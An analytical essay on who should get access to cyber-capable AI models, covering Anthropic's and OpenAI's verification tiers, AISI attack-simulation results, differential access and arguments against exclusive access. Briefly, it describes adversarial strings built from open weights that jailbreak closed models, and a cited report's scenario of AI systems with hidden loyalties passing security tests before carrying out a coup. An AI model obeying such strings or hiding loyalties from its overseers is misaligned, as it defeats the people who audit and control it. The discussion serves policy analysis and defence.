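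These checks cover open-source code, so they can't show how many of the partners' ten thousand flaws were severe. They are still a reason to treat that figure cautiously, especially as Anthropic did not say who rated the flaws.

### How long the head start lasts

There would be much less reason to give large technology firms access first if attackers had an equally good model at the same time. The best public measurements of the firms' lead over attackers come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

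Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in April. By the end of that month, AISI had seen OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finish it too, in 2 of 10 attempts compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this to mean that the promised head start was vanishing faster than expected. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* adds that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on separate expert-level tasks.

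AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos was also the only model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The gap was wider than the first reports suggested, but ten attempts is a small sample, and two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

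Epoch AI reached a similar view from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that the version of Mythos that partners received was about 7 months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (range 1 to 5). The uncertainty is large, but a lead of a few months over the closest rival seems plausible.

The argument is about attackers, though, and OpenAI restricted its most permissive cyber model to vetted defenders. A better estimate of the deadline is the arrival of a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long attack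 run also cost less with the open models, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, which did not get as far, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models.

AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 was matching models from November 2025 and February 2026, which predate that jump. The next open model, Kimi K3, came close enough to be worrying. The Chinese company Moonshot released it on 16 July, 100 days after Glasswing began, and later published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, found it significantly below the newest frontier models. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, TechInformed reported. No model had completed that test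 before April.

Mythos Preview's lead is clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI judged it a clear advance in exploitation, but was unsure how much better it was at finding flaws for the same money, since Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching. Mythos found one more vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

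This weakens the case for exclusive access. A firm that wants to patch its code mostly needs to find flaws, and older public models were already good at that. Mythos was furthest ahead at exploiting flaws, which is what an intruder needs. A supporter can reply that writing an exploit is also the surest way to show that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws matter. Because people are the bottleneck, these advantages could save a lot of time.

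The race continues after a rival catches up with Mythos Preview. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The test had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave them a better start than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of only 15.4 hours and $168. A firm that spent the summer fixing the flaws Mythos had found may need to search again with a newer model.

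### What fits into five months

If attackers get unsupervised access to a comparable model five months after the partners do, defenders will have about 150 days, from 7 April to early September. Five months is near the middle of AISI's range.

Anthropic says a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Using those 45 days as a rough allowance for installation:

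- Fast case: 14 days to patch + 45 to install = 59 days
- Slow case: 90 days to patch + 45 to install = 135 days

To protect most users before its lead runs out, a company has to find a flaw by day 91 in the fast case and by day 15 in the slow case. Both calculations leave out the time needed to verify the flaw, and the two-week average presumably covers only bugs that someone has already fixed, which excludes the slowest ones.

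Five months is plenty when a company runs the software itself. Cloudflare can fix its own servers without asking customers to install anything. Browsers like Firefox update themselves on most people's machines, so Mozilla can deliver fixes almost as easily. A hospital or factory that tests each update before installing it will take longer, and some devices rarely get updates. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched it, but manufacturers still have to send the patch to their devices.

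The five months were far too short to patch open-source code as a whole. Garrity's two figures for patched flaws, 202 and 421, date from just before the deadline, when Anthropic's models had produced 26,153 candidate flaws. Many of those candidates may be duplicates or unimportant, but thousands of real flaws were probably still unpatched. Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard that even after maintainers release a patch, it may not be installed on many machines.

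A head start for large firms is useful even if they fix only some of their flaws, because attackers can't later use the ones they have fixed. Its value depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. There is a little evidence that different searchers do, since Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. This overlap also makes it dangerous to leave thousands of findings in a queue, because an attacker might find the flaws before the maintainers hear about them.

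The timing supports giving early access to firms that can update their own products quickly. Early access helps much less for everyone who has to wait for someone else's patch. For them, Anthropic recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Anthropic has business ties to some of the firms on its partner list. Amazon, a launch partner, is investing $25 billion in Anthropic, according to Capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, through their cloud platforms, so they may earn money when other participants use it. Google also competes with Anthropic to build the best models. A critic could reasonably ask whether Anthropic chose these firms because the world most needed them protected or because it wanted to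 keep them happy.

Anthropic says it chose the launch partners because their systems make up a very large part of what attackers can target, and the organisations added in June because an attack on the code of any one of them could be catastrophic. Anthropic doesn't discuss the conflict of interest in the launch or expansion announcements. But any sensible list of the firms that maintain the world's most used software would include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so their selection is weak evidence of favouritism.

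The security companies are a harder case, because they compete to sell protection to the same customers. Shares in seven of them fell by 5 to 11 per cent in March after news of Mythos leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Of those seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got the model in April, and Netskope reportedly got it in June. Having a tool for two months that a competitor can't buy is a commercial advantage, even if the company uses it only for defence.

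Anthropic promised that it and its partners would share what they learned, and it has offered some of the programme's tools to other qualifying security teams. At the launch it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be best placed to continue the work. Such a body would deal with the conflict more directly, but in October Anthropic was still running the programme, with the US government helping to review applicants for the top tier.

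### Hospitals and utilities

Anthropic conceded in June that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented among the first partners. Organisations from those sectors joined eight weeks after the launch, along with others, many of them vendors whose code other organisations rely on. A small hospital or a town's water company would have had little chance of qualifying under a rule based on whether an attack could affect 100 million people.

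The argument for giving large technology firms access first is that a small hospital can't rewrite Windows or the software in its scanners. It depends on its suppliers for fixes, and suppliers with access to Anthropic's Mythos model can fix the software for thousands of hospitals at once. In August, Anthropic added that the fastest way to reach the people defending hospitals and utilities was to put the model into security products they already used. They would get alerts and suggested patches without having to qualify for access to the model or learn to run it.

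That seems right, but the help came late. Anthropic announced it 136 days after the launch, and the partners' products with Mythos 5 inside were still "coming soon". If the lead was five months, only two weeks of it remained. The hospital would also have to install the patches its suppliers had been producing since April, probably with far fewer security staff than any of the launch partners had. Since October, small hospitals and utilities have been able to apply directly for the lowest tier of Anthropic's verification programme, which includes Mythos models for defensive work. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days.

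## The case for admitting any researcher who passes a check

The lowest tier of Anthropic's verification programme, which small hospitals can now join, also admits people who apply on their own behalf, without an employer. An independent researcher shows a government photo ID, describes the security work she does, and may have to take a live selfie.

Supporters of admitting any researcher who passes a check point out that a request doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in "my code", and who may want to patch the code or attack it. A developer that knows who is asking can treat defenders and attackers differently. Employer size is a poor substitute for that knowledge, because large firms employ some careless and dishonest people, and many skilled researchers work alone.

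Supporters also argue that useful knowledge is scattered among people no developer would think to invite. Max Justicz co-founded a robotics startup and pursues security as a hobby. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz uploaded a photo of his driver's licence to get access, then pointed GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a flaw and asked for bugs "as bad or worse". Within two hours he had one that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code and issued a patch.

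A rule based on how many people an applicant's software protects would have excluded Justicz. His case alone can't show what share of flaws independent researchers find, and he knew where to look. It can also worry opponents of open access, because a criminal can show a driver's licence too. The argument for open access depends on checks that can distinguish researchers from criminals and are cheap enough to run on thousands of people.

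### Differential access

In 2025 researchers turned this reasoning into a plan for developers. The plan, called differential access, aims to shape who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Developers refuse dangerous requests. They also identify defenders who would benefit and help them adopt the tools, because attackers may steal a comparable model, download one or build their own.

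The developer assesses what its model can do and decides what it most wants to protect. It then rates possible users on how securely they could handle the capability and how much other people depend on them. If the risk is low, it can open the model to everyone and promote it to defenders. At medium risk, it manages access with identity checks and separate controls on the more dangerous features. At the highest risk, it denies access by default and makes exceptions for a few defenders.

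Independent researchers mostly belong in the middle category. The plan calls them "force multipliers", along with universities and people who take part in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. They don't run power grids, but they can take up new tools quickly, and many look for flaws in open-source code that might otherwise get little attention. For them the plan proposes a scheme that works as follows:

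1. Everyone gets a model with filters on requests and answers. The filters block dual-use work such as writing an exploit.
2. A researcher who needs that work proves her identity when she signs up.
3. She authenticates herself again whenever she wants to use the restricted features.
4. She may also have to accept more detailed logging and multi-factor authentication, which help the developer to prevent or notice misuse of a stolen account.

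The plan is for a community of perhaps tens of thousands of skilled people. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, has over a million registered users, although most are probably inactive or hobbyists.

Developers might hesitate to admit so many people if they could be liable for what those people do. The plan therefore suggests that governments offer safe harbour, or protection from legal action, to developers that apply agreed safeguards and to independent researchers who use the tools for security work.

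The plan also limits the case for admitting individuals. Independent researchers are hard to oversee because they are numerous and scattered, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a new model were much more dangerous. If a model could automate whole cyber operations, its owner might let only a few people use it directly and offer everyone else a service, such as a simulated attack on their systems. Differential access therefore supports admitting thousands of researchers to a moderately dangerous model, but not to every model. By the plan's own account, any particular level of access is hard to justify without more rigorous work on how attackers would use the capability.

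### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, which began in February 2026, closely resembles the scheme for individual researchers. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. Anyone who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only level. On his blog, Willison (2026) describes the individual check as a photo of a government ID, processed by a company called Persona. OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need to join, presumably because it hoped its filters would come to block less legitimate work.

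When OpenAI announced in April that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly automate, and advanced defensive tools that would reach legitimate users "large and small". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

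The first members OpenAI named publicly were mostly large organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 were also launch partners of Project Glasswing. OpenAI gave some of its $10 million in grant credits to security specialists, including Trail of Bits and Semgrep. The list is only weak evidence that large firms dominated the programme, since a company has little reason to name the individuals it admits.

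OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows what a verified user gains, using examples that involve a known flaw in React, software that many websites use. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions, but still declines to run the attack against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, writes a program to attack live targets, tries it on a test service and breaks in.

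OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure, so passing an identity check was not enough to get the most permissive model. Yet the company said it had trained the model mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for offensive testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

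The test consists of requests that Blue is not meant to cover, so it understates the tier's value to someone who analyses malware or reviews code. It also measures how often a model responds rather than how good its answers are. But for a researcher who develops exploits, Blue was hardly better than an ordinary account.

At the time, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals. Its next restricted release, on 1 September, was narrower, limiting the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of "alpha testers". The company told Fortune (2026) that the group included individuals as well as organisations, but described them as responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. It declined to name the organisations.

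### What a verified individual gets now

By 30 November, individuals could no longer apply for Red. OpenAI says the tier is currently for approved businesses and that some individuals may have access as an exception, but individuals can't apply for an exception. The table shows what each kind of user gets.

| Models | Individual approved for Blue | Organisation approved for Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
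| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access with separate approval |

An individual who passes the check therefore gets fewer refusals from older or less capable models, but faces the same safeguards as everyone else on the newest ones. This fits Justicz's complaint to Fernholz that OpenAI seemed to have made Blue less useful for finding vulnerabilities. Even organisations in Red have had to wait for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI planned to extend to the whole tier in the weeks after launch, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

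Individuals also have to keep meeting the security requirements. Since 1 September they have needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device, or they return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The requirement is a fairly cheap way to make stolen accounts less useful, and a self-employed researcher can meet it as easily as a bank can.

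The lack of an appeal is harder to defend. In August OpenAI told applicants that they could not retry or appeal after a failed verification, and that support staff could not override or explain the result. Some individuals lost Blue access after OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process. OpenAI invited them to verify again under the current rules, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI had adopted objective checks to avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access, but a mistaken rejection without explanation or appeal may still seem arbitrary to the person rejected.

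### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The table shows the rules Anthropic published in early December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
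| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Background checks | Not required | The organisation attests to them | The organisation attests to them |
| Time to decide | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently longer | No target; reviewed with the US government |

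All three tiers include Anthropic's Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2, but they differ in how much the safeguards block. An approved individual can therefore use a recent Mythos model for defensive work, with safeguards adjusted for that work. On paper, this is more than OpenAI offers the same person, because its Blue approval changes nothing on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The Defense tier shows that a developer can offer a strong model to people it has checked only lightly, if it keeps the more dangerous uses blocked. Anthropic requires participants in the programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. From 15 December it will also require Defense users to have phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and will stop accepting long-lived API keys.

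Anthropic gives applicants more recourse than OpenAI does. Someone it rejects can apply again after seven days, and an organisation that asks for a higher tier gets any lower tier it qualifies for while it waits.

### Two people who want to develop exploits

Suppose two people want Anthropic's help with exploit development, which requires Red Team Access. One is an independent researcher with 15 years' experience who is credited with 30 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The other joined a penetration-testing firm three months ago. He has no certifications and has never found a serious flaw, but his firm is accredited by CREST, a body that certifies security testers.

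The researcher can apply only as an individual, and Anthropic doesn't accept individual applications for Red Team Access, so her 30 entries don't help her get it. The highest tier open to her is Defense Access, which covers bug bounty work and flaws she finds and reports independently. At that tier, she can use a Mythos model to check whether a vulnerability is real.

The junior tester's firm applies once, and he doesn't have to apply himself or show that he has ever developed an exploit. The firm's CREST accreditation meets the requirement for evidence, though Anthropic may still refuse. The firm also has to attest that it has controls such as background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. If Anthropic approves the firm, an administrator can give the tester one of the 75 places, provided he belongs to the team named in the application and meets the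 same security requirements.

Using the model on clients' systems requires another approval, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week. Clients see only the finished work, as in OpenAI's partner programme. Within those limits, the junior tester can do work that the researcher can't.

OpenAI's rules produce much the same result. The researcher could apply for Blue and hope for an exception to use Red. The tester could use Red once his firm was approved and had switched on his access, but the firm would probably have to join the separate partner programme before serving clients.

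The strangest part is that Anthropic accepts one recent CVE credit in a testing firm's own name as enough evidence for a Red Team application, even without an accreditation, but doesn't accept thirty in a person's name. The researcher might get around this by registering a one-person company, using its name to report the next flaw she finds, and applying as a firm. Anthropic requires a business registration at least a year old only from small firms that lack stronger proof, such as a CVE credit. She would still have to put the security controls in place and attest to a background check on herself.

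If that worked, she would have the same skills and intentions as before, and Anthropic would have learned little about her. The rule probably exists because a firm can supply what a lone applicant usually can't: managed devices, a supervisor who may notice odd behaviour, and contracts it could lose if an employee misused the model. Those are good reasons to prefer organisations for dangerous work, but they apply much less to a one-person company.

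Differential access offers a better answer to the researcher's problem. A developer could set up a closed research environment where individuals with strong records use the tools on machines the developer controls. The environment would supply many of the controls that an employer otherwise provides. The developer could judge the researcher on the kinds of evidence it already accepts from firms, such as CVE credits, certifications and redacted test reports. This would cost more than checking a driver's licence, and a researcher might dislike working on someone else's machines. But she could qualify for the level of access she needs on her own record, which neither company's application process currently allows.

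### Biology

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't carry over to biology. Anthropic's programme adjusts only cyber safeguards, and restrictions on biological research stay in place at every tier. The plan for differential access would sometimes go further by removing a model's biological skills before software defenders receive it, so that a dishonest insider couldn't use them.

AI models were already good at laboratory problems by 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published that year, contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many with images. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their own specialities, even though they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. These results suggest that a model could give a trained person useful advice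 when an experiment fails, though they don't prove that it could guide a novice through the physical work.

Götting and colleagues advised bringing this kind of help under the existing rules for dual-use technology in the life sciences. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, told Time magazine that a researcher in a university biology department should be able to ask how to manipulate dangerous viruses, but someone who had just opened an account should not. OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model.

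Hendrycks's example relies on a researcher's affiliation as well as their identity, which makes more sense in virology than in software security. Work on dangerous viruses needs a laboratory, whereas a person can find a serious flaw in Linux at home with a laptop. A legitimate laboratory normally has a biosafety committee that can confirm who works there and on what, so few honest virologists would lose access if an institution had to vouch for them.

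Biological harm is also harder to reverse. A maintainer can patch a software flaw within weeks of hearing about it, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. For biology, then, the better version of this position is to admit any researcher whose institution confirms the work is approved, rather than anyone with a valid ID.

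## The case against exclusive access

Critics of exclusive access think it is dangerous for any group to be able to do something that nobody outside it can, whether that group is a large technology firm, a small vetted team or a set of credentialed researchers. A university laboratory with sole use of a powerful model would worry them for much the same reasons as a large company would.

Critics make three independent arguments against exclusive access. The first is that a capability few people have may give them power over everyone else. The second is that a small group may contain nobody who would object if it misused that power. The third is that a society that relies on keeping a capability scarce may be badly prepared once more people have it.

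### Howard's haves and have-nots

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their development.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. A regulator who demands that guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. Meanwhile, people with full access can retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, nobody will be able to compete without full access, so Howard expects ambitious people to steal a model, spend about $100 million training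 their own, or work their way into the organisations that have one. He expects this to end in a society of "haves" and "have-nots", and probably in violence.

Parts of this argument conflict. If models are as easy to steal as Howard thinks, no company will keep one to itself for long. His haves include big companies, governments, organised crime and anyone whose friends pass on a copy. Having so many rivals with the full model would be bad, but it is different from one small group dominating everyone else. The losers would be people who obey the rules, such as a small firm that has only the narrow service when a criminal with the full model attacks it.

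Howard's argument is also conditional on AI becoming the most powerful technology in history. He says that if progress hits a limit, the rules he opposes would at worst be unnecessary and somewhat helpful to big companies, and that "we can live with it". The restricted cyber models of 2026 probably fall between these two cases. A group that can break into a well-defended network in a day has a serious advantage over people who can't, but not enough power to govern a country.

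Howard thought there was time to wait and learn, and cited a forecast of a less than 1 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. That forecast now looks much less reliable, which weakens his case for patience but makes his argument about power more urgent.

### What publishing the weights would change

Howard proposes letting everyone use the most powerful models, although he admits that open source is "not a silver bullet". But publishing a model doesn't give everyone the computers needed to run it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, conclude that open weights give outsiders more say over how people apply a model, but much less over who builds the next one. The large laboratories still have most of the computing power, data and skilled staff. Publishing can even strengthen the original developer, which can build outsiders' improvements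 into its own products and hire people who already know its tools.

Open weights help a lone attacker more reliably than they help anyone keep a rich company in check. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B cost an estimated $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while a 750-word prompt cost an estimated 0.2 to 6 cents, or at most $60 for a thousand prompts. An attacker may need only one critical flaw, so a few runs could be enough. Someone who wants to keep a large developer in check may have to match thousands of copies of the model running day and night.

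Howard might reply that ordinary people could pool their computers. He wrote that more computing capacity was used for games than for AI in 2023, and that volunteers had already lent their computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home. He concedes that this would be difficult to organise on a large scale.

Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on others. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

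Some opponents of publishing a dangerous model's weights would rather share its benefits in other ways. A developer could release the model in stages or give researchers deeper access through an interface. It could also let identified partners download copies, each with its own digital fingerprint to help trace leaks. They acknowledge that these methods don't make up for everything lost by keeping the weights private. To spread control over AI, they suggest involving the public in major decisions about it and giving democratically selected boards authority inside the laboratories.

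### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more specific danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report published by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and his co-authors think AI that is more capable than people could remove this obstacle in several ways:

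- **Loyal AI staff:** A political or military leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalties:** Someone in charge of an AI project builds a hidden loyalty into its systems. The systems pass security tests, the armed forces deploy them, and they later carry out the coup.
- **Exclusive access:** A few executives or officials keep for themselves AI that outperforms people at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

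Suppose the head of an AI company and two colleagues have sole use of a model that is far better at hacking than anything the government's defenders have seen. They could read their opponents' messages, learn who was likely to resist and plan around that resistance. Others wouldn't know to look for the intrusion, because they wouldn't know the capability existed.

The report's remedies don't require anyone to publish weights. Developers should make and enforce rules against misuse, though these would help here only if they bound the developers' own executives. Developers should also audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

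On this view, independence matters more than numbers, so fifty people from five rival institutions may check each other better than five thousand employees who answer to one chief executive.

This argument relies on reasoning about future systems, since nobody has staged such a coup. The cyber models that developers now share with selected customers don't come close to making one possible. Armies still consist mostly of people, and Epoch AI put Mythos Preview only about seven months ahead of the trend. A better example of exclusive access is a model that never leaves the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Even so, many employees use it, so three executives would find it harder to exploit in secret. If Anthropic followed the strictest version of the small-group position and gave only a handful of people access to Model 2, it would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk that Davidson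 and his co-authors describe.

The power argument and the case for a small cleared group both weaken if the capability doesn't stay scarce. If anyone can download an equivalent within months, the insiders can't use it to dominate people for long. If Howard is right that AI will help its owners build better AI, the lead could last much longer, which would make exclusive access both more protective and more dangerous.

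### Who would object

The argument that exclusive access limits dissent relies less on speculation about the future. People who abuse their position usually need help, or at least silence, from those around them. A small group has fewer people who might refuse, and whoever picks its members may prefer people who are unlikely to object.

Suppose n people could notice some serious wrongdoing, and each has a probability p of refusing to take part or reporting it. If they decide independently:

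chance that somebody objects = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of fifty people has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 64 per cent. If the leader has chosen loyal people and each one's chance is only 0.5 per cent, it falls to about 22 per cent. With five hundred people at 0.5 per cent each, it would be about 92 per cent. The individual probabilities are invented. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which is probably untrue of people who work closely together and owe their places to the same person, so it probably overstates the chance of an objection in a small group.

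Vetting doesn't have to select for loyalty to a leader. A background check might look for debts, lies and criminal connections, and someone who passes it can still report their boss. But a group's members change over time, and a group that starts out honest may not stay that way if Howard is right. He expects people who crave power to seek senior positions at the organisations with the best models, or in the government departments that decide who may have them.

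Choosing academics would help less than one might hope, because their research may depend on an AI company even though their salaries don't. Seger and colleagues warn of "independence by permissions", in which researchers work honestly but the developer controls what they can study by deciding what access they get. They also expect laboratories to favour outside collaborators who support their market interests. Researchers who could lose access after an unwelcome finding have a reason not to report it.

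AI agents make the problem worse because fifty people can direct thousands of them and may no longer need the colleagues who might have objected. If the agents run on a model with reduced safeguards, they are also less likely to refuse.

The best reply is that limiting who uses a capability doesn't require limiting who inspects its use. A company could let twenty people run a model and have two hundred others, some from outside the company, read the logs. Inspectors might find an exploit in the logs, so some of them would need vetting too, but they would be much less dangerous than additional users because they couldn't ask the model for one.

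RAND recommends that people check samples of logged activity, mainly to prevent theft of model weights. The same logs could expose misuse by a company's leaders if someone the leaders can't dismiss reads them. Inspections would have to cover the leaders' own accounts and any agents working for them, and someone would need the authority to act on the findings.

This reply answers most of the argument about dissent. It is weaker against the argument about power, since inspectors who discover a plot may not be able to stop people with a much more capable model. It also doesn't help a hospital that needs to defend itself against outsiders.

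### Resilience instead of scarcity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise "nonproliferation", meaning limits on how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They prefer resilience, which means preparing beforehand so that attacks succeed less often and do less damage.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake message to trick an employee. The criminal might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email, and neither request reveals the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely mainly on email filters, browser protections and staff training, which also work when the attacker uses a stolen model, a foreign model or no model at all. They take the same approach to biology, where they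 want checks on people who order dangerous materials. Howard likewise argues that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

Critics of exclusive access worry mainly that scarcity can end suddenly. Someone may leak the weights, or a technical advance may make a similar model cheap to train. A society that has relied on keeping the model secret then has little else to protect it. Scarcity also leaves many products depending on the same few models, so a weakness in one model affects every product that uses it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

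Kapoor and Narayanan cite two precedents in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The first is automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They were freely available to both attackers and defenders, and they became standard defensive tools. The second is encryption software, which the US government tried to restrict and which now protects online banking.

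The comparison with fuzzers works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but somebody still has to turn the crash into an attack. The models that AISI tested in 2026 could carry out a whole intrusion. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the early internet was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

Seger and colleagues apply a useful test, taken from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, for deciding when openness helps defenders. The answer depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on solutions, how good those solutions are and how easily they spread. Publishing an ordinary software flaw often favours defenders, because attackers would probably have found it and an automatic update usually fixes it. Seger and colleagues tentatively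 conclude that publishing a powerful AI model probably favours attackers, because weaknesses in a model are harder to fix and people who dislike a new restriction have a reason not to install the update that adds it.

They were writing mainly about flaws in AI models, but the same questions apply to flaws that a model finds in other software. Releasing a strong cyber model would do least harm where defenders can patch quickly, as Cloudflare and Mozilla can. It would be much riskier for open-source projects, whose maintainers already have a long backlog. An attacker needs to get through only once, and can start on the day of release. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

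They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They object to making restriction the main defence when open-weight models are only months behind. Their position on cyber models is therefore compatible with giving defenders a short head start.

They are more suspicious of governments that restrict access. They ask whether a measure acts on harm that hasn't happened, whether it burdens people who aren't responsible for it, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more often the answer is yes, the stronger the justification should be. The answer to at least the first two questions is yes for the June order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models.

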